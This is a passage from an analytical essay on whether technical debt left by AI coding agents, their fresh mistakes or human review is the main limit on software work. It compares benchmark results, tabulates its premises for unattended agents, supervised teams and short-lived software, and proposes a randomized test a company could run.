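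Debt and review also affect each other. People have to review agents' code partly because it may contain faults or bad design. If agents reliably wrote sound code, a company could safely review less of it, so reducing debt would ease the review bottleneck. A team with more reviewers would also catch more debt before it entered the program. An estimate that treats the two as separate will probably understate the importance of both.

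### Mistakes on the first attempt

Unattended agents don't have to wait for human reviewers, but debt is still not their only limit, because they often get the current task wrong. In SWE-Maintain, removing all the damage from the agents' earlier work would raise the solve rate on later tasks by 14 percentage points and still leave two-thirds of them unsolved.

The newer models in BOBA failed about 9% of requests when working in sequence and 5% when given each request separately, so fresh mistakes again did slightly more harm than inherited ones. In SWE-Milestone, working in sequence cut scores by more than half, which suggests that inherited mistakes did more harm, although its scoring formula exaggerates the effect of unrepaired faults.

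Fresh mistakes also cause most inherited faults, so better first attempts would reduce both. This supports the view that stronger models will shrink the debt problem, at least for broken behaviour. The evidence is weaker for poor structure, since the newer models in SlopCodeBench still let complexity build up in a few large functions.

### Where each premise holds

The argument has a different result for each way of using agents:

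| Premise | Unattended agents on lasting software | Supervised teams | Short-lived software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most work changes existing code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agents add debt faster than anyone clears it | Yes, unless they have thorough tests | Not always: rules and regular cleanup can help | Often, but it rarely matters |
| Debt lowers later success | Yes for faults, uncertain for structure | Yes for faults, uncertain for structure | Rarely, because few changes follow |
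| Rewriting doesn't cancel debt | Uncertain: the successful rewrites had supervisors | False for some debt in well-tested programs | False: the owner can generate the program again |
| No other limit binds first | Uncertain: fresh mistakes often cost more | Probably false: review and understanding | False |

The argument is strongest for agents that maintain a program for months with weak tests and without supervision, as in HumanLayer's experiment. Even then, most of the damage researchers can measure comes from programs behaving incorrectly, so better tests would probably help more than tidier code.

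Technical debt hinders supervised teams, but it is probably not their largest limit at present. A company could test this by randomly assigning some teams to spend a month on cleanup, giving others the same amount of extra time for review, and leaving the rest alone. Six months later, it would count how many of each group's changes had reached users and still worked. If the cleanup teams did best, debt would be the bottleneck at that company.
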